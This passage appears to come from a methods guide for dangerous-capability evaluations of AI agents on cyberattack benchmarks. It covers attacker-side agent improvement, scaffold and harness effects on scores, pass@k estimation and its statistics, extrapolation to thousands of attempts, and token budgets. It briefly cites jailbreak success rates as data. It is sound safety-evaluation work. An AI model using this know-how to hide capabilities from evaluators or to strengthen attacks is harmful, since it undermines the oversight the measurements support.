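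### What an attacker can improve for $36

An attacker who has the model can also look for a better setup, and may be able to automate the search. Wei and colleagues tested how much an attacker could improve an agent with eight hours of computing on an H100, a data-centre processor, at a total cost of less than $36. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a model with downloadable weights, in a scaffold designed for capture-the-flag tasks. The attacker could improve the agent in five ways, using only the model and feedback on whether the agent had solved a task.

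| Method | What the attacker does | What the budget covers |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Runs more attempts | Up to 33 attempts of 20 rounds |
| More rounds | Lets each attempt run longer | 5 attempts of 50 rounds |
| Prompt refinement | Has the model read its last failed attempt and add advice to the prompt | Up to 15 refinements |
| Self-training | Trains the model on its own successful attempts | One round of training, with up to 3 attempts afterwards |
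| Workflow refinement | Has the model rewrite the scaffold's main loop and keeps the best version | About three new versions |

Wei and colleagues used three benchmarks: InterCode CTF, with 100 tasks from a competition for high-school students; NYU CTF, with 200 tasks from a university competition; and Cybench. More attempts and more rounds each helped on all three, with diminishing returns. They tested the other methods only on InterCode CTF.

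Ten of the InterCode tasks were impossible for the agent. Seven needed servers that no longer ran, two hid the flag in an image the model could not read, and one lacked a file. Wei and colleagues removed these tasks, as METR's procedure would require, because even a perfect agent could not have scored more than 90% with them included. They used 54 of the remaining tasks for development and 36 for testing.

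Wei and colleagues report, as their main result, a gain of more than 40% relative to the baseline on InterCode CTF. The baseline pass@1 was 0.58, so the new score was above about 0.81, whereas a gain of 40 percentage points would have meant 0.98. The agent went from solving about 21 of the 36 test tasks to solving more than 29.

The comparison also sets a pass@1 baseline against best results that are pass@k scores. An evaluator who already reports pass@10 has captured some of this gain and should not expect another 40% from a better scaffold. Extra attempts explain only part of the gain, because prompt refinement did better than plain repetition with the same amount of computing. The model apparently learned from its failures, much as METR expects evaluators to do.

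Self-training with ten passes over the training examples raised the model's pass@1 on the development tasks, but it also made the model's attempts more alike and lowered pass@k for larger values of k. Evaluators who look only at pass@1 could easily miss this drop and choose training that may be a mistake when an attacker gets many tries.

Wei and colleagues reviewed seven earlier evaluations, including some by OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that none had used prompt refinement, self-training or workflow refinement. They tested an older model, and they tried these methods on fairly easy tasks, so the gain may be a different size on current models. Prompt refinement is still worth trying before concluding that a model can't do something, because its cost is low. But it requires retries, so it would not help an attacker who has only one chance at a live target.

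### One model in five scaffolds

A more direct way to measure what a scaffold contributes is to keep the model fixed and change the scaffold. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran a mid-range model called alias2-mini on 33 of the Cybench tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Mistral's Vibe and two security scaffolds, CAI and the much smaller GCAI. Each scaffold had one run per task, in a container with the same standard security toolkit and with the same time limit for each task.

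| Scaffold | Tasks solved (of 33) | Total cost | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 15 | $5,122 | $341 |
| Codex | 15 | $1,713 | $114 |
| Mistral Vibe | 10 | $970 | $97 |
| GCAI | 10 | $1,279 | $128 |
| CAI | 7 | $727 | $104 |

The same model solved twice as many tasks in the best scaffolds as in the worst, and chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Codex and CAI had different results on ten tasks, of which Codex solved nine and CAI one. If each scaffold were equally likely to win such a task, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The evidence that Codex beats GCAI is weaker. Codex solved every task that GCAI did, plus five more, and a split that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

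The scaffolds also had different limits. CAI stopped after $10 or 100 turns, while GCAI restarted after failed attempts until time ran out. CAI's low score may therefore reflect its limits as much as its tools, and GCAI's "single run" could include several attempts. On one task that no scaffold solved, the model read 5.3 million tokens in Codex and 18.2 million in Claude Code, so the same token budget could be generous for one scaffold and tight for the other.

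The cost figures are doubtful. Thirty-three runs with a $10 cap should cost at most $330, less than half of the $727 listed for CAI. An appendix lists total costs of $118 for CAI and $1,431 for Claude Code. It also lists 19 solved tasks for CAI and 18 for Claude Code, which would reverse their order in the main results. The counts in the main results are the better ones to use because they match the paper's task-by-task list, but the experiment needs to be repeated before anyone relies on the ranking.

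Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that the best harness is a combination of scaffolds. Between them, the four scaffolds other than Vibe solved 17 of the 33 tasks, two more than the best single scaffold. But running four scaffolds means trying each task at least four times. In an earlier test with different limits, alias2-mini solved 16 of the same tasks at pass@3, so repeating one scaffold might have produced most of the gain. When the researchers reran the four scaffolds in parallel, the scaffolds again solved 17 tasks, but not the same 17. The tasks they missed this time included the only one that Codex alone had solved in the first run.

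The total rose to 19 when the scaffolds could share notes, again with one run per task. A fairer test would compare four runs of Codex with one run of each of the four scaffolds, at the same total cost.

Seven of the eight authors work at Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini, CAI and GCAI. Their commercial interest does not explain the ranking, since neither of the company's scaffolds came near the top. It is a bigger concern for the conclusion that scaffolds work best in combination, because the paper also presents CSI, the company's system for combining them.

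METR found smaller differences when it compared scaffolds by measuring the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes about half the time. Neither Claude Code nor Codex outperformed METR's default scaffolds. METR used its own general tasks rather than network attacks, and both models are now old. The result still suggests that a developer's commercial product is not automatically the best scaffold for its model, and that an evaluator with a well-tested scaffold may lose little by keeping it.

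Claude Code and Codex also tied in the Cybench comparison, which fits METR's result. So differences between capable scaffolds may be modest, but a scaffold that lacks something the model depends on can greatly lower the score.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 gives a clear example of such a loss, although it does not test a dangerous capability. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the same hidden games in two harnesses and published both results on the same day. The model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with human players, so it measures efficiency as well as completion.

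In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model chooses which notes to carry forward from one step to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction when the conversation gets long. OpenAI designed both features for its models.

The two headline scores were measured at different levels of reasoning effort, 62.7% at maximum and 99.9% at high. With both harnesses at maximum effort, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, so the harness accounted for a gap of about 36 percentage points. At high effort, the gap was 45 points.

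The effect of reasoning effort depended on the harness. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, but in the Provider Adapter it was at least 96.7% at every setting, including no reasoning. An evaluator who used only the Provider Adapter might have concluded that effort makes little difference, although scores that close to 100% leave little room for improvement. At maximum effort, the run cost about $17,300 in the Provider Adapter, compared with $26,100 in the Standard harness.

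OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the mechanism in July, using the older GPT-5.6 Sol. After each action, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every step. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about one-sixth as many output tokens.

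OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than the leaderboard suggested, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra also support this conclusion. The explanation is plausible because OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available. The low scores were largely what METR calls spurious failures, and the fix was general and required no knowledge of the games.

A similar error in a dangerous-capability evaluation could be serious, because a long cyberattack also requires an agent to remember what it has tried and why. Many cyber agents can save notes to a file, which would reduce the effect of the error. Still, an evaluator who sees an agent repeatedly rediscover the same facts should check whether the harness is deleting the agent's reasoning.

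### One common scaffold, or the best for each model

Evaluators who test several models can run them all in one scaffold or look for the best scaffold for each. ARC Prize defends its Standard harness by arguing that every model faces the same minimal interface, so their scores are comparable. With a common scaffold, a difference in scores cannot be due to one team spending longer on its tools. Evaluators can also run a new model in last year's scaffold to measure how much the models have improved.

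Such comparisons are misleading when the scores come from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement was 55 percentage points on the same harness, but the mixed comparison made it look like 92.

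But a common scaffold may suit one developer's model better than another's. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features already available for Claude. If it did, the two models did not have the same opportunity, even though the official rules were the same.

The disagreement also affected the ranking. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, far above Sol's official 7.8% but below the 38.3% that OpenAI obtained for Sol with its own settings. These scores don't show which model was better, because OpenAI's result is for the public games, where Sol had scored higher even in the official harness.

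François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, would exclude a harness that was made for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that the developer offers to every user, as long as testers report the settings and the cost, though he says using different settings for different models creates "a potential parity issue". ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses.

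Chollet's line needs some adjustment for dangerous-capability evaluations. A scaffold that contains hints about the test tasks would inflate the score, so evaluators should exclude it. A scaffold designed for cyberattacks in general is legitimate, even if no developer offers it as a standard setting, because a capable attacker could build one.

Choosing the best scaffold for each model gives a closer estimate of what such an attacker could achieve, but it makes the score depend on engineering effort. If a developer spends months adapting a scaffold to its own model and an afternoon on a competitor's, the difference in scores will partly reflect the difference in effort.

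Trying several scaffolds and reporting the highest score also biases the result upward. Suppose four scaffolds each have a true average of 15 out of 33 tasks solved. By luck, the best of them could average as many as 18 when tested. Evaluators can avoid this bias by choosing the scaffold on development tasks and then running only that one on the test tasks. This is the safest way to follow METR's advice to use the highest-performing version.

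The choice should depend on the decision that the score will inform. To decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, evaluators should use the best scaffold they can find, because an artificially low score could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with weak safeguards. If a model scores 15% in a common scaffold and 26% in one selected on development tasks, evaluators should compare the 26% with a 20% threshold. Whether a competitor's model would also score higher in a scaffold selected for it doesn't matter for this decision.

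To rank models or track progress over time, evaluators need a common scaffold, with each developer's general memory features switched on where possible. They can also run the older model in the new scaffold to separate gains from the model and gains from the tools. If the old model scores 10% in the old scaffold and 25% in the new one, and the new model scores 40% in the new scaffold, then changing the model within the new scaffold accounts for only 15 of the 30 points gained.

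Reporting both results takes more work but serves both purposes. Evaluators should also report how much effort went into each scaffold and which version they used. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues fixed Claude Code at version 2.1.87 and Codex at version 0.104.0. Without such details, another team could run the same model on the same tasks a few months later and get a different score only because the scaffold had changed.

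## Counting attempts: how pass@k is estimated

After choosing a harness, evaluators must decide how many times the model will try each task and how to turn the results into a score. Pass@k is the suitable score if the attacker in the threat model can retry freely and recognise a success. Evaluators can only estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts, and two ways of calculating it from the same attempts can give results ten percentage points apart.

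### From attempts to an estimate

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, whatever happens in the other attempts. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.2 and five attempts, this is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67.2%.

In practice, nobody knows p. An evaluator who runs n attempts and sees c successes could estimate it as c/n and put that number into the formula. But this plug-in method gives results that are too low on average, as Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed when they tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. They used a different formula:

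estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With ten attempts, two successes and k = 5, there are 252 possible groups of five attempts, and 56 of them contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 77.8%. The plug-in method gives 67.2%.

Each of the 252 possible groups of five consists of independent attempts, so before the test is run, the probability that all five fail is (1 − p)^5. The expected share of groups that contain only failures is therefore also (1 − p)^5, even though the groups overlap, because expected values can be averaged without assuming independence. In this test that share is 56/252, so 1 − 56/252 is an unbiased estimate of pass@5, meaning that it is right on average. The argument works for any n and k with n ≥ k.

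The plug-in method amounts to drawing five of the ten attempts with replacement, so the same failure can come up twice. The probability of five failures is then (8/10)^5. Without replacement, it is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6, which is smaller because each failure drawn leaves fewer behind. Multiplying the fractions one by one also works better on a computer, since C(n, k) can be enormous.

If the true p is 0.2, the plug-in result in this example happens to be exactly right, and the unbiased estimate is ten points too high. The advantage of the unbiased formula appears only when one considers all the results that ten attempts could produce:

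| Successes in 10 attempts | Chance of this result if p = 0.2 | Unbiased estimate of pass@5 | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 26.8% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| 2 | 30.2% | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 91.7% | 83.2% |
| 4 | 8.8% | 97.6% | 92.2% |
| 5 or more | 3.3% | 99.6% or more | 96.9% or more |
| **Average** | | **67.2%** | **59.4%** |

The plug-in method is almost eight points too low on average. The bias shrinks as n grows, but Chen and colleagues found that a little remained even when n was more than five times k. A team that ran more attempts would therefore tend to report a higher pass@5 for the same model.

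To score a whole benchmark, evaluators calculate the estimate for each task and average the results.

The proof also assumes that the evaluator chose n in advance. If the evaluator instead stops at the first success and records the success rate as one divided by the number of attempts, a model with a true rate of 20% would get a recorded rate of about 40% on average, because a lucky first attempt counts as 100%. The evaluator can still report whether the model solved each task within k attempts, since stopping after a success doesn't change that result.

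### How many attempts to run

The unbiased formula needs at least k attempts to estimate pass@k. It can't estimate pass@12 from ten attempts, for example, because ten attempts contain no group of twelve. The plug-in method still gives a figure in this case, but it is an extrapolation.

If n equals k, there is only one group, so the estimate for each task is either 0% or 100%. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) gives the variance of this estimate as (1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(2n), where p is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. With p = 0.2 and k = 5, the standard deviation is 47 percentage points for a single task. Running ten attempts and still estimating pass@5 reduces it to 29 points, and running twenty reduces it to 19. On a benchmark of 40 such tasks, the standard errors of the average score are about 7, 5 and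 3 points for five, ten and twenty attempts per task.

Chen and colleagues ran 200 attempts per problem for values of k up to 100. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a paper on a different type of language model, recommends running two to four times k attempts. That range is a reasonable default for an average over many tasks, but when a decision depends on a single task, even four times k attempts leave the 19-point error above.

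The noise also affects comparisons between models. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) ranked 11 models on four sets of competition maths problems and measured how many attempts each scoring method needed to settle on the ranking from 80 attempts per problem. On one set, pass@k needed about 70 attempts on average, compared with 44 for a method based on average accuracy. On two others, pass@k often failed to settle.

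But the reference ranking was based on average accuracy, which favours the second method. A model that solves a few tasks every time and a model that solves many tasks occasionally can rank differently under pass@1 and pass@8, and both rankings can be correct. The experiment is a good reason not to use pass@k as a noisy substitute for pass@1, but a weaker reason to avoid it when the attacker really gets eight tries. Hariri and colleagues also object that there is no exact formula for the uncertainty of pass@k. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) have since derived one in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*.

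The best model settings can also depend on k. Temperature controls how much a model's outputs vary. For one version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. An evaluator who tunes settings on pass@1 and then reports pass@100 may underestimate what an attacker with 100 tries could get.

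### What zero successes prove

If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is 25.9%. A model with success rate p fails ten times with probability (1 − p)^10, which is 5% when p is 25.9%. Ten failures are good evidence against higher rates, but they do not rule out lower ones.

A model that succeeds on 25.9% of attempts would have a pass@12 of 97.3%, so ten failures in the test are compatible with almost certain success for an attacker who gets twelve tries.

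More generally, after n failures and no successes, the upper bound on pass@k is 1 − 0.05^(k/n). If n equals k, the bound is always 95%, which rules out very little. To get the bound below 20%, evaluators need more than 13 times as many attempts as the attacker.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on p | Upper bound on pass@12 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 97.3% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 69.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30.2% |
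| 300 | 1.0% | 11.3% |

The usual formula for error bars is useless after zero successes, because it estimates the standard error from the observed success rate and so gives an error of exactly zero. Hariri and colleagues recommend a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior assumption about p and updates it with the results. If every value of p is equally likely beforehand, then after ten failures there is a 95% chance that p is below 23.8%, close to the bound of 25.9%.

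Pooling attempts across tasks gives a tighter bound, but only on the average success rate. If a model fails ten times at each of 20 tasks, the upper bound on its average success rate is 1.5%, but its success rate on any one of those tasks could still be as high as 25.9%. A low average is therefore not very reassuring when a single task matters most, such as breaking into a widely used browser.

A success rate estimated from a single success is also very uncertain. If the 4.16% in Irregular's network challenge came from one success in 24 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.1% to 21.1%. At about $40 per run, the average cost per success could be anywhere from less than $200 to more than $35,000.

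### The same pass@1 with a different pass@k

So far, the examples have used a single task or tasks of equal difficulty. In a real benchmark, success rates vary from task to task, and pass@k depends on how they vary. Here are three benchmarks with a pass@1 of 20%:

| Success rates | pass@1 | pass@12 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% on every task | 20% | 93.1% |
| 40% on half the tasks, 0% on the others | 20% | 49.9% |
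| 100% on a fifth of the tasks, 0% on the others | 20% | 20% |

For a given pass@1, pass@k is highest when all tasks are equally hard, and it is never lower than pass@1. A reader who calculates 1 − 0.8^12 from a published pass@1 of 20% therefore gets the highest possible pass@12. Any error makes this result too high, whereas the plug-in error for a single task makes the result too low on average.

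The gap can be very large. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had several models attempt maths and programming problems up to 10,000 times each. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, had a pass@1 of 0.02% on a set of competitive programming problems. If every problem had been equally hard, its pass@10,000 would have been about 86%. The actual figure was 7.1%, because the model's few successes came from a small share of the problems.

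These differences affect the risk. If a model always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, retrying doesn't help an attacker, and the risk depends on which tasks the model can solve. If it solves every task 20% of the time, an attacker who can retry unnoticed will eventually solve almost all of them. Publishing the number of successes on each task lets readers tell these cases apart.

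### Few attempts and few tasks

An estimate can be uncertain because the model made few attempts at each task or because the benchmark contains few tasks. Milletarì and Kundu separate these two sources of uncertainty. Suppose the evaluators draw M tasks at random from a larger population and run n attempts at each. The variance of the estimated pass@1 is then

(τ² + average of p(1 − p)/n) / M

The term τ² is the variance of the success rates between tasks, which extra attempts cannot reduce. The other term is the noise from individual attempts, which shrinks as n grows. Adding tasks reduces both.

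Take the benchmark on which the model succeeds 40% of the time on half the tasks and never on the others. With 40 tasks, the standard errors are:

| Attempts per task | Error for these 40 tasks | Error for the population they came from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 points | 6.3 points |
| 10 | 1.7 points | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 0.5 points | 3.2 points |

Going from 10 to 100 attempts per task makes the estimate for these 40 tasks much more precise, but barely improves the estimate for the wider population of tasks. One attempt at each of 160 tasks would make the population estimate as precise as 100 attempts at each of the 40, with 160 attempts in total instead of 4,000.

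The column to use depends on the claim. Evaluators need more attempts at a particular cyber range to report how often a model gets through it, but they need to test the model on more systems to claim that it can break into many hardened ones.

*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) illustrates a common way of calculating error bars for pass@k, based on how much the estimates vary between tasks. These error bars suit claims about a wider population of tasks, but they are too wide for claims about the tested tasks alone because they include differences in task difficulty, which are fixed for a given benchmark.

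The population figures also assume the tasks are independent random draws, which is rarely true of security benchmarks. Designers often take several tasks from the same competition or choose tasks because they look interesting. Milletarì and Kundu warn that extra attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

### Predicting the score for thousands of attempts

An attacker with a private copy of the target might try thousands of times. Most evaluators couldn't afford that many attempts, so they may want to run a few dozen and predict the results of the rest.

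Brown and colleagues made such predictions look possible. In their experiments, pass@k rose smoothly over several orders of magnitude. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, one model went from solving 15.9% in one attempt to 56% in 250. Many of their curves roughly fitted the formula

pass@k ≈ exp(a × k^b)

where a and b are negative numbers chosen to match the data. The negative logarithm of pass@k, which is close to the failure rate when most tasks are solved, then follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides it by the same factor. The fit was not universal. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model, departed from it clearly on a set of formal maths proofs.

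A power law is surprising here because, on any one task with success rate p, the chance of failing all k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially and so much faster than a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference by the spread of task difficulty. After k attempts, the model has probably solved most tasks whose success rate is well above 1/k, so the average failure rate depends on how many harder tasks remain.

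For example, suppose the tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is then 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after 9 attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. On a single task with p = 0.5, the failure rate is 0.2% after 9 attempts. Each task's failure rate falls exponentially, but the average falls more slowly, as a power law, because the remaining failures come from harder and harder tasks.

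Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent −b exactly when the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1). A smaller b means more very hard tasks and slower gains from retrying. This also explains why jailbreaking Llama 3 8B (getting it to comply with harmful requests) was an exception, with a success rate that rose faster than any power law. Every request had worked within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no long tail of very hard ones.

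They suggest that power laws may be common partly because benchmark designers deliberately include tasks of varying difficulty. If so, the slope partly depends on which tasks were chosen, and evaluators should not apply one benchmark's slope to another.

The simplest way to extrapolate pass@k is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k and k, but Kazdan and colleagues list several problems with this method. The estimates for different values of k come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are noisier than others. The true curve may not be a power law, or may become one only at values of k beyond the data. In their tests, the fitted lines often predicted pass rates above 100%.

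Their own method has three steps.

1. Give the next attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, choosing the one with the fewest attempts if there is a tie. This concentrates the budget on hard tasks, which determine pass@k when k is large.
2. Find the beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) that best explains the number of successes and attempts on each task.
3. Average 1 − (1 − p)^k over that distribution.

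Kazdan and colleagues checked their predictions for k up to 1,000 against records of 10,000 attempts per problem in maths, programming and jailbreaking. Their predictions were the closest overall, and for some models their mean squared error was less than a tenth of the older methods'.

In one simulation with 64 tasks and only 256 attempts in total, the new method's typical error for pass@1,000 was about 0.2 percentage points. The method Schaeffer and colleagues had used, with attempts spread evenly across tasks, was off by about 17 points. But the simulated success rates came from a uniform distribution, which is a type of beta distribution, so the new method's main assumption was true by construction. It may not be true for real tasks.

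### Why more tasks cannot replace more attempts

Singh and Singh (2026) show in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that any such prediction depends heavily on this assumption. If evaluators run n attempts per task and count how many tasks have each number of successes, the counts determine pass@k for k up to n. For larger k, the same counts are usually compatible with many values of pass@k, even with an unlimited number of tasks.

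Two attempts per task are not enough to determine pass@12, however many tasks a benchmark has. Suppose a model succeeds 40% of the time on half the tasks in benchmark A and never on the others. In benchmark B, it succeeds 15% of the time on about 94% of the tasks and always on the other 6%. With two attempts per task, it is expected on both benchmarks to succeed twice on 8% of tasks, once on 24% and never on 68%, so even a million tasks would not help an evaluator tell A from B. But pass@12 is 49.9% on A and 86.6% on B. A third attempt at each task would separate these two benchmarks, but other pairs would still be indistinguishable.

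Singh and Singh used the 10,000-attempt records published by Brown and colleagues to measure the size of the problem. They calculated which values of pass@1,000 would be compatible with the results of 16 or 64 attempts per task, assuming unlimited tasks with the same mix of difficulties. They report failure rates, and the table gives the corresponding pass rates.

| Problems and model | pass@1,000 from the full records | Range compatible with 16 attempts | Range compatible with 64 attempts |
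|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths, Llama-3-8B | 93.3% | 83.2% to 99.9% | 93.2% to 93.4% |
| Competition maths, Llama-3-70B | 96.9% | 92.5% to almost 100% | 96.8% to 96.9% |
| School maths, Llama-3-70B | 99.8% | 99.5% to 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Competitive programming, Llama-3-70B | 28.7% | 22.5% to 49.7% | 28.7% |

They emphasise the ratio between the highest and lowest possible failure rates, which is more than 2,600 for the larger model on competition maths and only 1.5 on competitive programming. For a decision based on a pass-rate threshold, however, the programming range matters more, because it covers 27 points and could easily include the threshold, while the maths range is less than 8 points wide.

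With 64 attempts, the ranges are very narrow, but they don't include the uncertainty from having only 100 to 150 tasks. Their width also depends on the mix of task difficulties. In a simulated benchmark with evenly spread success rates, 64 attempts still left the highest possible failure rate 22% above the lowest.

Singh and Singh also tested the beta-distribution forecast on counts from 64 attempts. For competition maths and programming, it underestimated pass@1,000 by 1 to 4 percentage points. For school maths, it predicted a failure rate of about 0.001%, but the actual rate was about 0.2%. One problem had a success rate of 0.13% while every other problem was above 20%, and a smooth curve could not fit that outlier. The error is tiny in percentage points, but a single very hard task could matter most in a dangerous-capability evaluation.

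Even the full records leave some doubt about Llama-3-70B's pass@1,000 on the 140 programming problems. The model failed all 10,000 attempts at 87 of them. Its pass@1,000 is 28.7% if those 87 are impossible for it, and about 32% if it has a very small chance of solving each one.

All these data come from older models working on maths and programming, so the error sizes may differ for agents carrying out cyberattacks. Singh and Singh's advice applies in both settings. Evaluators should estimate pass@k directly when k is no larger than n. For larger k, they should report the range of compatible values, label any single prediction as dependent on a model of task difficulty, and test that model on attempts they did not use to fit it. A team with 40 attempts per task could fit a curve to the first 10, predict pass@20 and compare the prediction with a direct estimate from the other 30.

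### What the formulas assume

All these calculations assume that the attempts are independent and that p is the same each time. That assumption fails if an agent can read notes from an earlier attempt, or if an earlier attempt has damaged a shared server. It also fails by design when the agent learns from its mistakes, as with the prompt refinement that Wei and colleagues tested. Evaluators can still count how many tasks such an agent solves within k tries, but they cannot use the subset formula or extrapolate from p.

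The harness also has to stay the same, because p depends on it. If evaluators raise the token budget halfway through a test and pool all the attempts, the result doesn't apply to either budget.

Finally, the checker has to be reliable, and pass@k is especially sensitive to false successes. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts. On a task the model cannot do, the estimated pass@1 would be about 1%, but pass@100 would be about 63%. Evaluators who report a large k should therefore inspect successes on tasks the model rarely solves, where a larger share of successes are false.

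Checkers can also reject correct answers. Brown and colleagues found that 35 of the 122 programming problems they checked had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests. In the school maths set, Llama-3-70B solved all but one problem at least once in 10,000 attempts, and the answer key for the remaining problem was wrong. Extra attempts can make up for a checker that only occasionally rejects correct work, but not for a wrong answer key.

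### Guessing on multiple-choice tests

Pass@k can reward guessing. A random guess on a four-option question is right 25% of the time, so ten random guesses include the right answer with probability 1 − 0.75^10, or 94.4%. A model with no knowledge of virology could therefore get that score at pass@10 on a four-option virology test.

This makes pass@10 a poor measure of knowledge. A model that knows the answers to half the questions and guesses the rest has a pass@10 of 97.2%. A model that guesses every answer scores less than 6 points below one that knows them all, compared with 75 points below at pass@1.

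Real models don't always guess at random, which makes the score even harder to interpret. A model that strongly favors one wrong answer may give it ten times and score 0 on that question, while a model that picks at random will probably score 1. Raising the temperature could improve pass@10 without adding any knowledge.

Having more possible answers reduces the problem but does not remove it. If a question has five statements and the model must select every true one, there are 31 possible answers, assuming at least one statement is true. Random guessing then gives a pass@10 of 28%. Guessing a free-text answer takes more attempts, but Brown and colleagues note that any model that gives every possible output a nonzero probability would eventually produce every correct answer.

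In experiments by Brown and colleagues, Pythia-160M, a very small model, solved 0.27% of competition maths problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. They scored only the final answer, so lucky guesses may explain part of this rise. When they read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers, they found more than 90% of it sound, but those answers came from a larger model working on easier problems.

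On multiple-choice tests, evaluators should report pass@1 or consensus@k instead.

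## Setting the budget and dividing it among attempts

The success rate p in the pass@k formulas applies to attempts of a particular length. If evaluators let each attempt run longer, p usually rises, but each attempt costs more, so the same budget covers fewer of them. Evaluators must therefore decide how much to spend on each task and whether to spend it on a few long attempts or many short ones.

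### What larger budgets revealed in cyber tests

Until late 2025, evaluators had little reason to pay for long attempts at cyber tasks. Many models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly raised the cost without improving results. To test whether this was still true, AISI and Irregular each ran models released before and during November 2025 on part of their private task collections. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and both used compaction or something similar.

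Older and newer models both did better with larger budgets, but the newer ones gained more. Recent models productively used budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow. The 8% of AISI's tasks that models solved only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens were among the harder ones.

AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. If each doubling adds 3.5 points, going from 10 to 50 million tokens, which is about 2.3 doublings, adds about 8 points. Gaining another 8 points would require a total budget of 250 million tokens, and 8 more would require 1.25 billion. The pattern has to stop eventually, since no success rate can exceed 100%, and it may stop just beyond the range that AISI tested.

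Individual runs were cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to about $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. Repeating the runs is what makes an evaluation expensive. At $10 per run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost $3,550 for one model, and 20 attempts would cost $14,200.

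AISI and Irregular note that they tested only cyber tasks and could not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, although models in the same type of scaffold differed in how well they used a large budget. They also say they ran enough attempts to show that success rises with budget, but too few to estimate the true success rates precisely.

Their comparison also doesn't hold total spending constant. An attempt of 50 million tokens costs about as much as five attempts of 10 million, and those five might have solved some of the same tasks.

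### The budget with the lowest cost per success

To choose a budget, AISI and Irregular suggest calculating the cost per success at several token limits and looking for the limit where it is lowest. At a very low limit, the cost per success is high because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the limit rises, but eventually rises again because the extra tokens go to attempts in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake or is working on something it cannot solve. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult challenges.

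This invented example has 100 attempts at one task, with tokens priced at 20 cents per million. Each attempt stops when it succeeds or reaches the limit. For simplicity, every success comes just as the agent reaches one of the limits in the table.

| Token limit | Successes in 100 attempts | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 | $40 | $40.00 |
| 5 million | 8 | $99 | $12.43 |
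| 10 million | 20 | $191 | $9.57 |
| 20 million | 26 | $351 | $13.52 |
| 50 million | 30 | $795 | $26.51 |

Cost per success is lowest at a limit of 10 million tokens. Doubling the limit to 20 million adds six successes for another $160, or about $27 each, which raises the average.

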